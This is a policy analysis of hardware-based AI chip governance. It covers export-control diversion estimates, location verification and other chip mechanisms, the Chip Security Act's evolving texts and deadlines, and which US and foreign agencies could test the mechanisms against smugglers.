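# Testing AI chip governance mechanisms before the law requires them

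## What the mechanisms are and what testing them means

Developers of advanced AI systems train and run them on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips working together, and only a handful of companies can design or make them. Governments therefore see controlling the chips as a way to steer how AI is developed and used, an approach called compute governance. Their main tool so far is the export control, a rule that requires sellers to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries or buyers.

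In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system. It restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists cyberattacks, the design of biological weapons and mass surveillance among the uses that worry American policymakers. The rules keep changing. In January 2026 BIS began to consider some sales of less advanced chips to China case by case. But in November it added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

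Diversion means moving an export-controlled chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. It usually starts with a legal sale. In one case CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* recounts American prosecutors' allegations that another group showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Such tricks succeed because neither the exporter nor BIS can reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. BIS has separate rules for renting computing time on chips that stay abroad.

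Nobody knows how much diversion there is. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that computing capacity equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing capacity in China. Epoch AI used two methods. It added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the number of vendors on the Chinese grey market by the volume each was likely to sell. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that ever comes to light, which Epoch AI could place only between 10 and 80 per cent.

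Nvidia disputes that the problem is serious. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a company spokesperson calls diversion "a drop in the bucket" and puts it at less than half of one per cent in recent court cases. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, but it includes an allowance for undetected smuggling, which court cases leave out. Other estimates differ even more. The research group C4ADS traced only 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in public trade records, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that to at least 1.5 million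 chips, though SemiAnalysis has not published a chip count. An evaluator should treat the size of the problem as uncertain by a factor of five or more, and testing chips will not reduce that uncertainty.

### The families of mechanism

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports on or restricts the chip's location or use. Firmware is low-level software that runs on the chip and that the manufacturer can update. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, uses the wider term "chip security mechanism", which also includes physical audits and company attestations. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the Act, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

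Which chips a mechanism can reach, and how soon, depends on whether it needs software, firmware or new hardware. A manufacturer can send software and firmware updates to chips that customers already own. Changes to the circuits reach only future chips, and major design changes typically take two to three years.

**Location verification** tells an outside party roughly where a chip is, or at least where it is not. GPS is unreliable for this because satellite signals often do not reach the inside of a data centre, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cost of faking them at about $200. Most current proposals favour delay-based location verification, which the bill calls "ping-based". It times a signal's round trip between a chip and a known server to work out the farthest the chip could be from that server. IAPS concluded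 that existing chip designs could probably support this with software alone. Nvidia has its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs. At the end of November 2026, the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

**Usage metering** records what a chip does, such as the number of operations it performs, and reports the total. A regulator could compare that total with what a company had declared about a training run. Chips already give their owners performance statistics through monitoring software. But an owner can alter or switch off ordinary software, so outsiders could rely only on a count that firmware produces and signs. Even a signed count would probably be unreliable if the owner were willing to open the machine, unless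 new hardware included protected counters.

**Operating licences** make a chip's operation depend on permission. In the version that CNAS calls offline licensing, each licence covers a set amount of work, after which the chip slows down or stops. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, wants unlicensed chips to refuse to start. *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (Infobae, 2026) reports that he plans a bill to require this next year. The Chip Security Act would let authorities locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Some firms already sell licences that switch particular chip features on or off remotely, so a basic version can run in firmware. But CNAS warns that manufacturers do not usually design these commercial features to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Smugglers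 would have the chip in hand, so a licence strong enough to stop them would probably need new hardware.

**Limits on connecting chips** rely on the fact that chips training a large model together must exchange data at very high speed. A chip could communicate at full speed with a fixed number of others and only slowly with the rest, so its owner could run ordinary workloads but not assemble a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. CNAS suggests letting the exporter update the limit as training methods change. Firmware might impose a crude limit on some existing chips, but a robust one would most likely require a new design. CNAS considers country-level location verification ready for immediate use, and recommends more research before using mechanisms for higher-stakes purposes.

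### One exchange, step by step

Location verification is the mechanism closest to becoming law, so this section follows one check from beginning to end. Before the chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer places a secret key inside it and records the matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signatures but cannot produce them. The secret key and the circuits that protect it are part of the chip's root of trust, which every later security check depends on. Suppose the buyer's data centre is in Malaysia and a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, is in Singapore.

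1. The landmark server picks a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
2. The chip combines the number with a description of the firmware it is running, and signs the result with its secret key. This signed statement of identity and firmware is an attestation.
3. The chip returns the attestation, and the server stops the clock when it arrives.
4. The server checks the signature against the public key on record. A valid signature shows that the holder of that key replied, and the fresh random number rules out a recording of some earlier reply.
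5. The server turns the elapsed time into a distance. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away along the cable.

The method's strength comes from step 5. A slow network or a deliberate pause can make a chip look further away than it is, but no chip can reply faster than the speed of light allows. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need about 45 milliseconds to reply to a signal from Singapore over fibre, however good the connection.

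All this assumes that the chip's key is still secret. Anyone who extracted it could load it onto a computer in Singapore and have that computer answer on behalf of a chip in Beijing, and both the signature and the timing would pass the server's checks. A chip disconnected from the internet sends no reply, so the authorities also need a rule for chips that don't respond. IAPS would treat a chip that stops reporting as suspicious, though a chip in storage also stops reporting. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American company's regional customers, or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

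### Four questions for an evaluator

An evaluation can examine whether a mechanism works, whether someone can defeat it, what it costs, and what harm it does. Public argument tends to conflate these four questions. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has since said Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia has not confirmed this and put nothing in writing. Even if Foster's account is accurate, it shows only that Nvidia's staff believed they could build the tracking mechanism, not whether a smuggler could get round it.

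Testing whether a mechanism works means testing it under ordinary conditions, with nobody interfering. Developers have already demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, using rented cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The demonstration shows that the steps above can run on real hardware, but only a larger trial can show how they would perform across hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres with very different networks.

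Testers have to attack a mechanism to find out whether someone can defeat it, and the answer depends on who the attacker is. IAPS expects delay-based checks to deter most smugglers but concedes that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate them. One of its examples is a private fibre line, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. If the server estimates distance from typical internet speeds, a chip on such a line will seem closer than it is. Estimates based on the physical limit on signal speed avoid this error but give a looser bound on the chip's distance.

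Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington have combined these first two questions into four criteria: a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that they had reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory tools and geolocation. He said only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria.

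Cost estimates vary widely depending on what they count. IAPS estimated that a software solution would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Neither sum is large relative to the value of the chips. The cost per diverted chip found is more useful to a regulator. The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any of them.

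A mechanism can harm people who have done nothing wrong. It might open a new security hole, slow a customer's work or flag a chip that is where it should be. Testers can measure all of these, but lost trust is harder to measure and can set in before a mechanism exists. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over allegations that its chips contained location tracking and remote shutdown (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied that its chips had any kill switch.

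Opponents of the bill often bring up the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with built-in government access. Only one commercial phone ever included it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The comparison fits delay-based checks poorly, because they need no access to a customer's data. It fits operating licences better, because anyone who stole the power to withhold licences could shut down other people's machines.

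### Before a mandate or after it

Testing a kind of mechanism before a mandate is meant to show whether it is fit to become a legal duty. The results may lead legislators to narrow, postpone or drop the duty. Most government product testing is certification, which comes after a law exists. The certifier takes the requirement as fixed and checks whether a particular company's product meets it. Both kinds of testing can use the same laboratory and much of the same equipment, but certification can miss flaws in the requirement itself. For example, a certifier could correctly pass every chip on the market because each one answers its landmark server as the law requires, while smugglers keep using a cheap workaround that the drafters never considered.

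The main argument for testing first is that mistakes are hard to undo. A flaw in a chip's circuits lasts as long as the chip is in use, and foreign customers who switch to another supplier may not come back. CNAS warned that rushing these mechanisms out without prior research and testing could force acute trade-offs between security and usability. In July 2025, industry bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. Companies that oppose a legal requirement have an obvious interest in a long review, which is a good reason to set a deadline for the tests but not to skip them.

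The argument against waiting is that smuggling continues in the meantime. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2025 alone, or about 40,000 a month. No mechanism would have stopped all of it, and Epoch AI thinks that recent arrests may have slowed the flow, so the monthly figure is closer to an upper limit on the smuggling that a delay would allow than an estimate of it. Supporters of the bill also argue that an imperfect mechanism can be useful. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but points out that a large smuggled data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips at once. Feldgoise agrees that the extra expense could deter some smugglers, though he calls the size of the effect unknowable. But a check that smugglers have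 learned to fool is worse than no check if it leads inspectors to look elsewhere, and the dummy servers suggest that smugglers will go to some trouble to mislead inspectors.

The weight each argument deserves depends on the mechanism. Delay-based location verification runs in software and firmware that the manufacturer can correct later, and Nvidia's tool is already in use. Testers could therefore study a working system while a modest legal duty takes effect. The case for waiting is much stronger for operating licences and connection limits, because an error could disable a lawful customer's machines and might be impossible to fix without replacing the chips.

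## What the Chip Security Act asks to be assessed, and when

An evaluator has to start with the wording of the Chip Security Act, which determines what a mechanism must do, when officials need the evaluation results and what they may do with them. The original 2025 version would have imposed a duty within six months and ordered a study afterwards. A June 2026 version puts a study first but leaves most security questions until after the duty applies.

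### From introduction to the defence bill

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. A week later, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' nearly identical *Chip Security Act*. On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 to send a rewritten version to the full House, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

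Huizenga then proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which often carries other measures because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is dated 28 June. It is the text Huizenga filed, which may differ from what the House adopted. The full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) described the bill's Asia provisions in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

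The Senate moved more slowly. Its Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June, but an attempt to open debate failed in July and the full Senate had not considered the bill by late September, according to Mondaq's *Senate NDAA Provision Seeks To Restrict Defense Industry Stock Buybacks, Shareholder Dividends*. Accounts also conflict on whether the Senate bill included the Chip Security Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that it already did. But the committee's June text, which Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces, lists no such section in its table of contents; the closest entry is a yearly assessment of how certain AI chips contribute to China's military capabilities. Senators may have added the Act to a later draft.

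*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers circulated revised wording for the final defence bill in November, and how the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed. Eastland's sources said the chip bills had undergone "minimal changes" but did not say which earlier text they meant. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final package, so the June dates are provisional, and evaluators should check them against the final text before planning tests around them.

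### What a mechanism would have to do

The 2025 bill would require exported chips to have mechanisms that "implement location verification". The June text would instead require mechanisms that allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others the Secretary of Commerce adds.

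The new standard is technically easier to meet in most places. Suppose a company moves a chip from Malaysia to Thailand without permission. Under the 2025 bill, a licensed exporter that received credible information about the move would have to report it. Under the June text's main requirement, a mechanism would only have to show that the chip had not gone to a destination of concern. For a chip in Malaysia, a signal that puts it within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore is enough to rule out China. For a chip in a data centre in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, the bound would have to be much tighter. An evaluator therefore can't judge a mechanism reliable from a single worldwide accuracy figure.

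The June text also accepts several kinds of evidence:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements from a company with its headquarters in the United States, or from another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server; or
- any other mechanism that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

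Companies that rely on their own statements must keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Because the definition accepts either pings or company statements, the Secretary could satisfy the law without requiring any pings. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud provider might submit statements about its data centre in Ireland, while a reseller in Malaysia has to use pings. This is consistent with Eastland's description of the bill in December as a requirement for location tracking or inventory monitoring.

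Testers therefore need to scrutinize audits and company statements as closely as software. Smugglers have already shown inspectors dummy servers, so an audit that counts servers without checking what is inside them could also fail the "reliable verification" standard.

Under the June text, the initial assessment must look for ways to detect both illegal diversion of a chip and illegal access to one, but the duty that follows covers only diversion. A location check can't detect a Chinese company remotely renting time on a chip that stays in Malaysia, so an evaluator should report on diversion and remote access separately.

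The reporting rules have also changed. Under the U.S. Senate bill, exporters would report credible information about diversion or tampering. The June text lets the Secretary require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a destination of concern, after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. A network outage that outlasts this period could therefore trigger a report about a chip that never moved. The final rule must say how long the period lasts, and testers could help by measuring how long ordinary outages and repairs take.

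### Two timetables

Both texts count their deadlines from the day the bill becomes law. The Secretary could act earlier.

| Time after enactment | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Day of enactment | No assessment begins | Initial assessment begins |
| 180 days | Location verification becomes mandatory; exporters must report diversion and tampering | No deadline for chip security mechanisms; separate Defense Department report on how China's missile force uses AI |
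| 210 days | No deadline | Report to Congress on the initial assessment |
| 270 days | No deadline | Proposed rule |
| One year | Assessment of additional mechanisms, with a report to Congress | Chip security mechanisms become mandatory; final rule |
| Two years | Assessment of newly developed mechanisms | Assessment of possible enhancements, with a report to Congress |
| Each of the next three years | Repeat assessment | Repeat assessment |

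If the president signed the June version on 1 January 2027, the report would be due on 30 July and the proposed rule on 28 September. The final rule and the duty would follow by 1 January 2028. Officials would have 60 days to turn the report into a proposed rule, then 95 days to collect comments and finish the rule.

The initial assessment, including consultation and writing, has to fit within the 210 days between enactment and the report. A test that takes longer would have to start before enactment for its results to be included in the report. Later results might still inform the final rule, but by then the Secretary would have told Congress which mechanisms to expect. Neither text prevents the Commerce Department from starting tests now.

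### What each assessment covers

For the initial assessment in the June text, the Secretary must identify possible mechanisms, develop incentives for the industry to adopt them, analyse their costs and recommend a set. The recommended set must be technically feasible and cost-effective, detect diversion and smuggling effectively, and ensure American technology leadership.

The assessment due by year two has a much more detailed list. It includes:

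- how feasible, reliable and effective various methods of preventing tampering are;
- how easily someone could tamper with, disable or manipulate those methods;
- whether they would slow the chips down or introduce new vulnerabilities; and
- how much it would cost to circumvent them at scale.

The initial assessment explicitly covers two of the four questions in the previous section, namely whether a mechanism works and what it costs. The text lists attacks and technical side effects only for year two, when the duty could already have applied for a year. A threat model describes who might attack a mechanism, and with what access, skill, money and aim. The June text mentions "updating and clarifying" threat models only as an example of research that the Secretary might support alongside the year-two assessment. But an evaluator needs a threat model at the start, because it determines which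 attacks to test.

The delay matters because, without an estimate of what circumvention costs, officials writing the first rule would not know which smugglers it was likely to stop. Suppose that a method of fooling a location check costs $200,000 to develop and another $50 per chip to use. A smuggler with 100 chips would pay about $2,050 per chip, but a smuggler with 2,400 chips, the size of the Malaysian order that CNAS described, would pay about $133. These figures are invented, but most software attacks have a similar pattern of high initial costs and low costs for each additional chip. A mechanism could therefore deter small smugglers but have little effect on large ones.

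The wording also does not clearly require anyone to attack the mechanism already in use and report what happened. On a strict reading, most of the year-two list applies to the methods the Secretary is considering as *enhancements*, not to the existing mechanism. A sensible official would still examine the existing mechanism's weaknesses first, because the purpose of the assessment is to improve it. The 2025 bill had a more serious version of this problem, because it would have made location verification mandatory at 180 days and its later assessment concerned only "additional" mechanisms.

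The Secretary could study attacks earlier under the June text. A set of mechanisms that "would effectively detect" smuggling arguably has to withstand attacks by smugglers, and the Secretary must consult experts in hardware security and cybersecurity from the start. But officials with seven months to finish an assessment are likely to concentrate on the tasks the law lists. If Congress wants evidence about attacks before the first rule, the simplest change would be to move the items on attacks from the year-two list to the initial one.

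There is a reasonable case for the existing order, because companies could probably correct the first mechanisms after a year of real use. But corrections could be slow. After completing the year-two assessment, the Secretary would have up to two more years to require enhancements, so a weakness might persist until four years after enactment. The power to require enhancements also applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it doesn't clearly cover chips that are already installed abroad and stay where they are.

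The range of mechanisms has narrowed too. The U.S. Senate bill required the Secretary to examine ways of verifying a chip's workload and of changing how illicitly acquired chips function. These categories would include usage metering and some operating licences. The June text drops both categories from its list, although the Secretary may still examine any other method that seems appropriate.

Neither the 2025 bill nor the June text requires hands-on testing, so officials could complete every assessment by interviewing experts and reading documents. Neither text mentions the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, or sets aside money for tests. The June text does require the Secretary to seek input from universities and federally funded research and development centres, but the Secretary could do that without giving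 them any chips to attack. BIS and NIST both belong to the Commerce Department, so the Secretary could bring NIST in without a new law, though an explicit instruction would make this more likely.

### "Feasible and appropriate"

Both texts limit the first requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", so companies have no legal duty to invent something within a few months. If a manufacturer developed a better technique eight months after enactment, the Secretary could not make it part of the first requirement, though it could become an enhancement later.

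An evaluator can still gather the evidence after enactment. A test in the fifth month could show what a technique could do on the first day if the testers used a version that existed then. They should therefore keep copies of the software and firmware available at enactment and record which chips could run them. Otherwise, a company could dispute the result by arguing that the testers used a later, better version.

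Neither text defines "feasible". It could mean that someone has made a technique work on a few chips, or that a manufacturer could apply it to everything it exports. A demonstration on rented servers would meet the lower standard but provide little evidence that the technique met the higher one. A feasible mechanism may also be insecure, working only until someone tries to fool it. The word "appropriate" gives the Secretary more discretion, and might justify rejecting a technique that is easy to build but also easy to defeat. Evaluators will have to turn both words into measurable criteria for passing.

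The June text adds another condition, that the duty applies only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in the Secretary's report. If the report recommended audits in most countries and pings in a few, the requirement should follow that pattern. Test results could therefore have the most influence through the report at 210 days.

The text doesn't specify what happens if no mechanism performs well enough to recommend. One reading is that no duty would apply, because the duty covers only recommended mechanisms. Another is that the Secretary must choose the best option available, since the text requires the Secretary both to recommend a set of mechanisms and to require one. Congress could resolve this by adding a sentence that covers this case.

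### The waiver and the limits

The June text lets the Secretary waive requirements after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary must give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis, and must find both that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and that they are inconsistent with national security. Existing export-control powers must also have failed to deal adequately with the volume of foreign chips outside the Act's reach. Evidence that smugglers can fool a mechanism might support the national security finding, but it would not satisfy the other conditions.

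The waiver responds to a concern, common among the bill's opponents, that buyers will turn away from American chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column, compares the bill with a 1998 law that placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. The columnist, who voted for that law as a congressman, argues that it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He fears that chip buyers will also avoid American products, and notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

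The comparison is a useful warning, but the two measures work differently. The 1998 law put satellites under much stricter export rules. The Chip Security Act would add a check to chip exports, but the June text also asks the Secretary to consider loosening controls for chips that have it. Some customers might accept a location check in return for easier access to better chips. Laboratory tests can't show how many would, but a trial with real customers could give an early indication.

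The June text also limits what the Act can oblige the Secretary to do. It doesn't direct the Secretary to require:

- mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which restricts where a chip will work;
- mechanisms that "meaningfully undermine" the chip's cybersecurity;
- location verification that needs physical changes to hardware; or
- mechanisms on chips inside the United States.

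These clauses prevent anyone from reading the Act as *directing* the Secretary to impose such requirements, but they don't forbid the Secretary to impose them. Another clause preserves the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law. The Act itself does not mandate operating licences that shut chips down, and it probably doesn't mandate limits on connecting chips. An evaluator preparing for the first rule should therefore give priority to location checks that run on existing hardware, along with audits and company statements.

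The cybersecurity clause needs its own testing, because finding out whether a mechanism meaningfully undermines a chip's security requires looking for weaknesses it introduces. But the June text lists new vulnerabilities as a subject for assessment only in year two. The Secretary would have to judge whether the first requirement complies with the clause without any specific instruction to gather the evidence.

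### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the requirements are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". An evaluator should consider these claims separately. "Untested" is largely fair if it means that nobody has published a large trial in which attackers try to defeat the mechanism. "Potentially infeasible" is harder to defend as a description of every option in the June text, since companies can carry out audits and inventories without new technology. It is also harder to defend for basic location checks, given the demonstration on H100 chips and Nvidia's own Fleet Intelligence tool.

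Foster's account of Nvidia's private assurance supports the same conclusion, but it is weak evidence because he cosponsors the bill and Nvidia has not confirmed it. According to Infobae, he also told MIT Technology Review that he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily. An answer might have shown whether the obstacle was technical or commercial. When the magazine questioned Nvidia in October, the company avoided answering. Nvidia had earlier confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

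When the sponsors introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the necessary technology already existed. After the committee vote in March, Huizenga described the bill as "scaling up best security practices", according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Much of their public case concerns the need for a law, which is a reason to want a working mechanism but not evidence that one exists. For example, Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that the United States needs confidence that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

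Of these claims, published work has demonstrated only a narrow version of the sponsors', that delay-based checks can run on at least one existing type of chip. Foster's account rests on private remarks, and the association's warning is a prediction about mechanisms it calls untested. The CSET finding that pings cost less than inspections comes from simulations and depends on their assumptions. None of this evidence shows how well a location check would work against a smuggler who has physical possession of the chip and a strong financial reason to defeat the check.

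## Choosing who tests and securing their access

No single American agency has the skill, legal power and independence to attack a location check and report the results. The most workable arrangement is probably for NIST to run the evaluation, a national laboratory or research centre to carry out the attacks, and BIS to use its export powers to get them access.

A body that had already tested location or usage mechanisms on AI chips would have a head start, but NIST's *Hardware Security*, a web page listing the agency's projects in this field, includes no such test. Brief web and news searches for tests by NIST or the Energy Department's laboratories also found none. The searches did not cover the British and German agencies, private laboratories or defence evaluators, whose results may be secret.

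### The candidates

| Candidate | Main strength | Main gap | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST hardware-security and cryptographic-validation staff | Measurement, standards and hardware research | No power to demand access | Not a regulator, but shares a department with BIS |
| CAISI | Working agreements with AI developers | Agreements cover models, not chips | Relies on companies' cooperation |
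| BIS | Can set conditions on export licences | Few staff to spare for testing | Would enforce the rule |
| Energy Department laboratories | Secure sites, large computers, chip specialists | Other work comes first | Customers and partners of chip companies |
| Defence and intelligence evaluators | Skilled attackers | Little freedom to publish | May want to keep a flaw secret |
| Federally funded research centres | Used to handling companies' secrets | Need an agency to sponsor the work | Must avoid conflicts of interest |
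| Private laboratories | Equipment and speed | Quality varies | Often paid by the company under test |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Experience with foreign suppliers' equipment | No power over US exports | Part of an intelligence agency |
| UK AI Security Institute | Experience of testing AI models | Chips are outside its main work | Relies on companies' cooperation |
| Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | Certifies secure hardware | No power over US exports | No stake in US export policy |

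NIST has the best claim to lead, because its job is to develop measurements and standards and it does not enforce export controls. Its hardware-security staff plan to study how to measure the information a chip leaks through its power use, and how to extract data from a chip with an electron beam. An attacker might use either technique to steal the key that a location check depends on. In 2015 NIST published a working method for checking the location of cloud servers, but it relied on an administrator to record each server's location in its hardware beforehand. That is useful to a customer who trusts the data centre's operator, but an export-control check has to work even if the operator is lying.

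NIST already knows many of the companies involved. At a workshop it held in January 2026, AMD, Intel, Micron and Qualcomm discussed tracing chips with defence and homeland-security officials. *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) describes this work, which mainly concerns a chip's origin and its path through the supply chain. Finding a chip that its owner has deliberately hidden is a different problem. NIST's cryptographic-validation staff have more relevant experience of organising tests, since they review the results after private laboratories examine the products.

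CAISI is a possible choice because it is the government's main point of contact with industry on testing commercial AI systems, but its published agreements concern AI models rather than chips. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often give it models with reduced safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

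None of this gives CAISI chips to test. An evaluator can test a model over a network connection, but extracting a key from a chip may require a laboratory with probes, lasers and people who know how to use them. The announcement doesn't mention firmware or manufacturers' keys, and Nvidia is not one of the three companies. CAISI's experience would still help in negotiations with chip manufacturers. The closest equivalent to a model with reduced safeguards is an engineering sample of a chip with its debugging functions unlocked, and a manufacturer may be just as reluctant to provide one as an AI company is to provide such a model.

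BIS has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but little capacity to test. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes it as chronically underfunded and understaffed, and suggests that it rely on the Defense Department and NIST for technical help. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), doubt that even this would fully close the gap. Staff shortages were already threatening to slow chip exports in April, according to CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026). American authorities have hidden tracking devices in certain chip shipments, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts, but tracking shipments doesn't prepare them to test a chip's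 firmware by attacking it.

The Energy Department's laboratories are better equipped. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps maintain the American nuclear arsenal, has been testing chips from the Israeli start-up NextSilicon, according to Republic World's *As Chip Industry Chases AI, US National Labs Look to Newcomers*. Those tests concern scientific computing, not resistance to attack. Sandia has also worked with Nvidia for years, and the two are developing new memory technology. That relationship could make access easier, but a laboratory that worries about its supply of chips may hesitate to embarrass a supplier.

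Sandia is a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that a contractor runs for the government. Federal procurement rules let these centres see more of companies' confidential data than ordinary contractors can. In return, the centres must be objective and avoid conflicts of interest. NIST already sponsors one for cybersecurity, which the non-profit MITRE runs, so NIST could commission part of the work from that centre without creating a new body.

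Defence and intelligence agencies probably have some of the best attackers, but their secret results would do little to settle a public argument about a law. An intelligence agency that found a flaw might also prefer to exploit it rather than report it. Foreign customers who remember the Clipper chip would have little reason to accept the National Security Agency's word that a new mechanism was safe. Its staff could be more useful as a second team that privately checks the first team's findings.

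The three European agencies could make test results more credible abroad. Europeans would probably trust a German finding that a location check doesn't expose customers' data more than an American one. The NCSC, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Germany's BSI, which set security requirements for smart meters, have more relevant hardware experience than the AI Security Institute, which shares most of CAISI's gaps. Manufacturers would have to agree to share their designs, though, and American export rules might restrict what they could send.

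### What the H200 rule already requires

Private laboratories already have a formal role in chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 chip, to case-by-case review. Under the rule, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the exporter's description before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory can test a representative sample, which it chooses itself.

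The rule names only performance measurements: processing power, memory bandwidth, the speed of connections to other chips, and the amount of memory in the package. These are meant to stop an exporter from shipping a more powerful chip than it declared. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the tests as covering "performance and security", but the rule lists no security test and doesn't mention location verification. It does require laboratories to confirm the "technical capabilities and functions" described in the application. If an application described a location check, a laboratory might therefore have to confirm that the chip had one, but it would not have to test whether anyone could fool the check.

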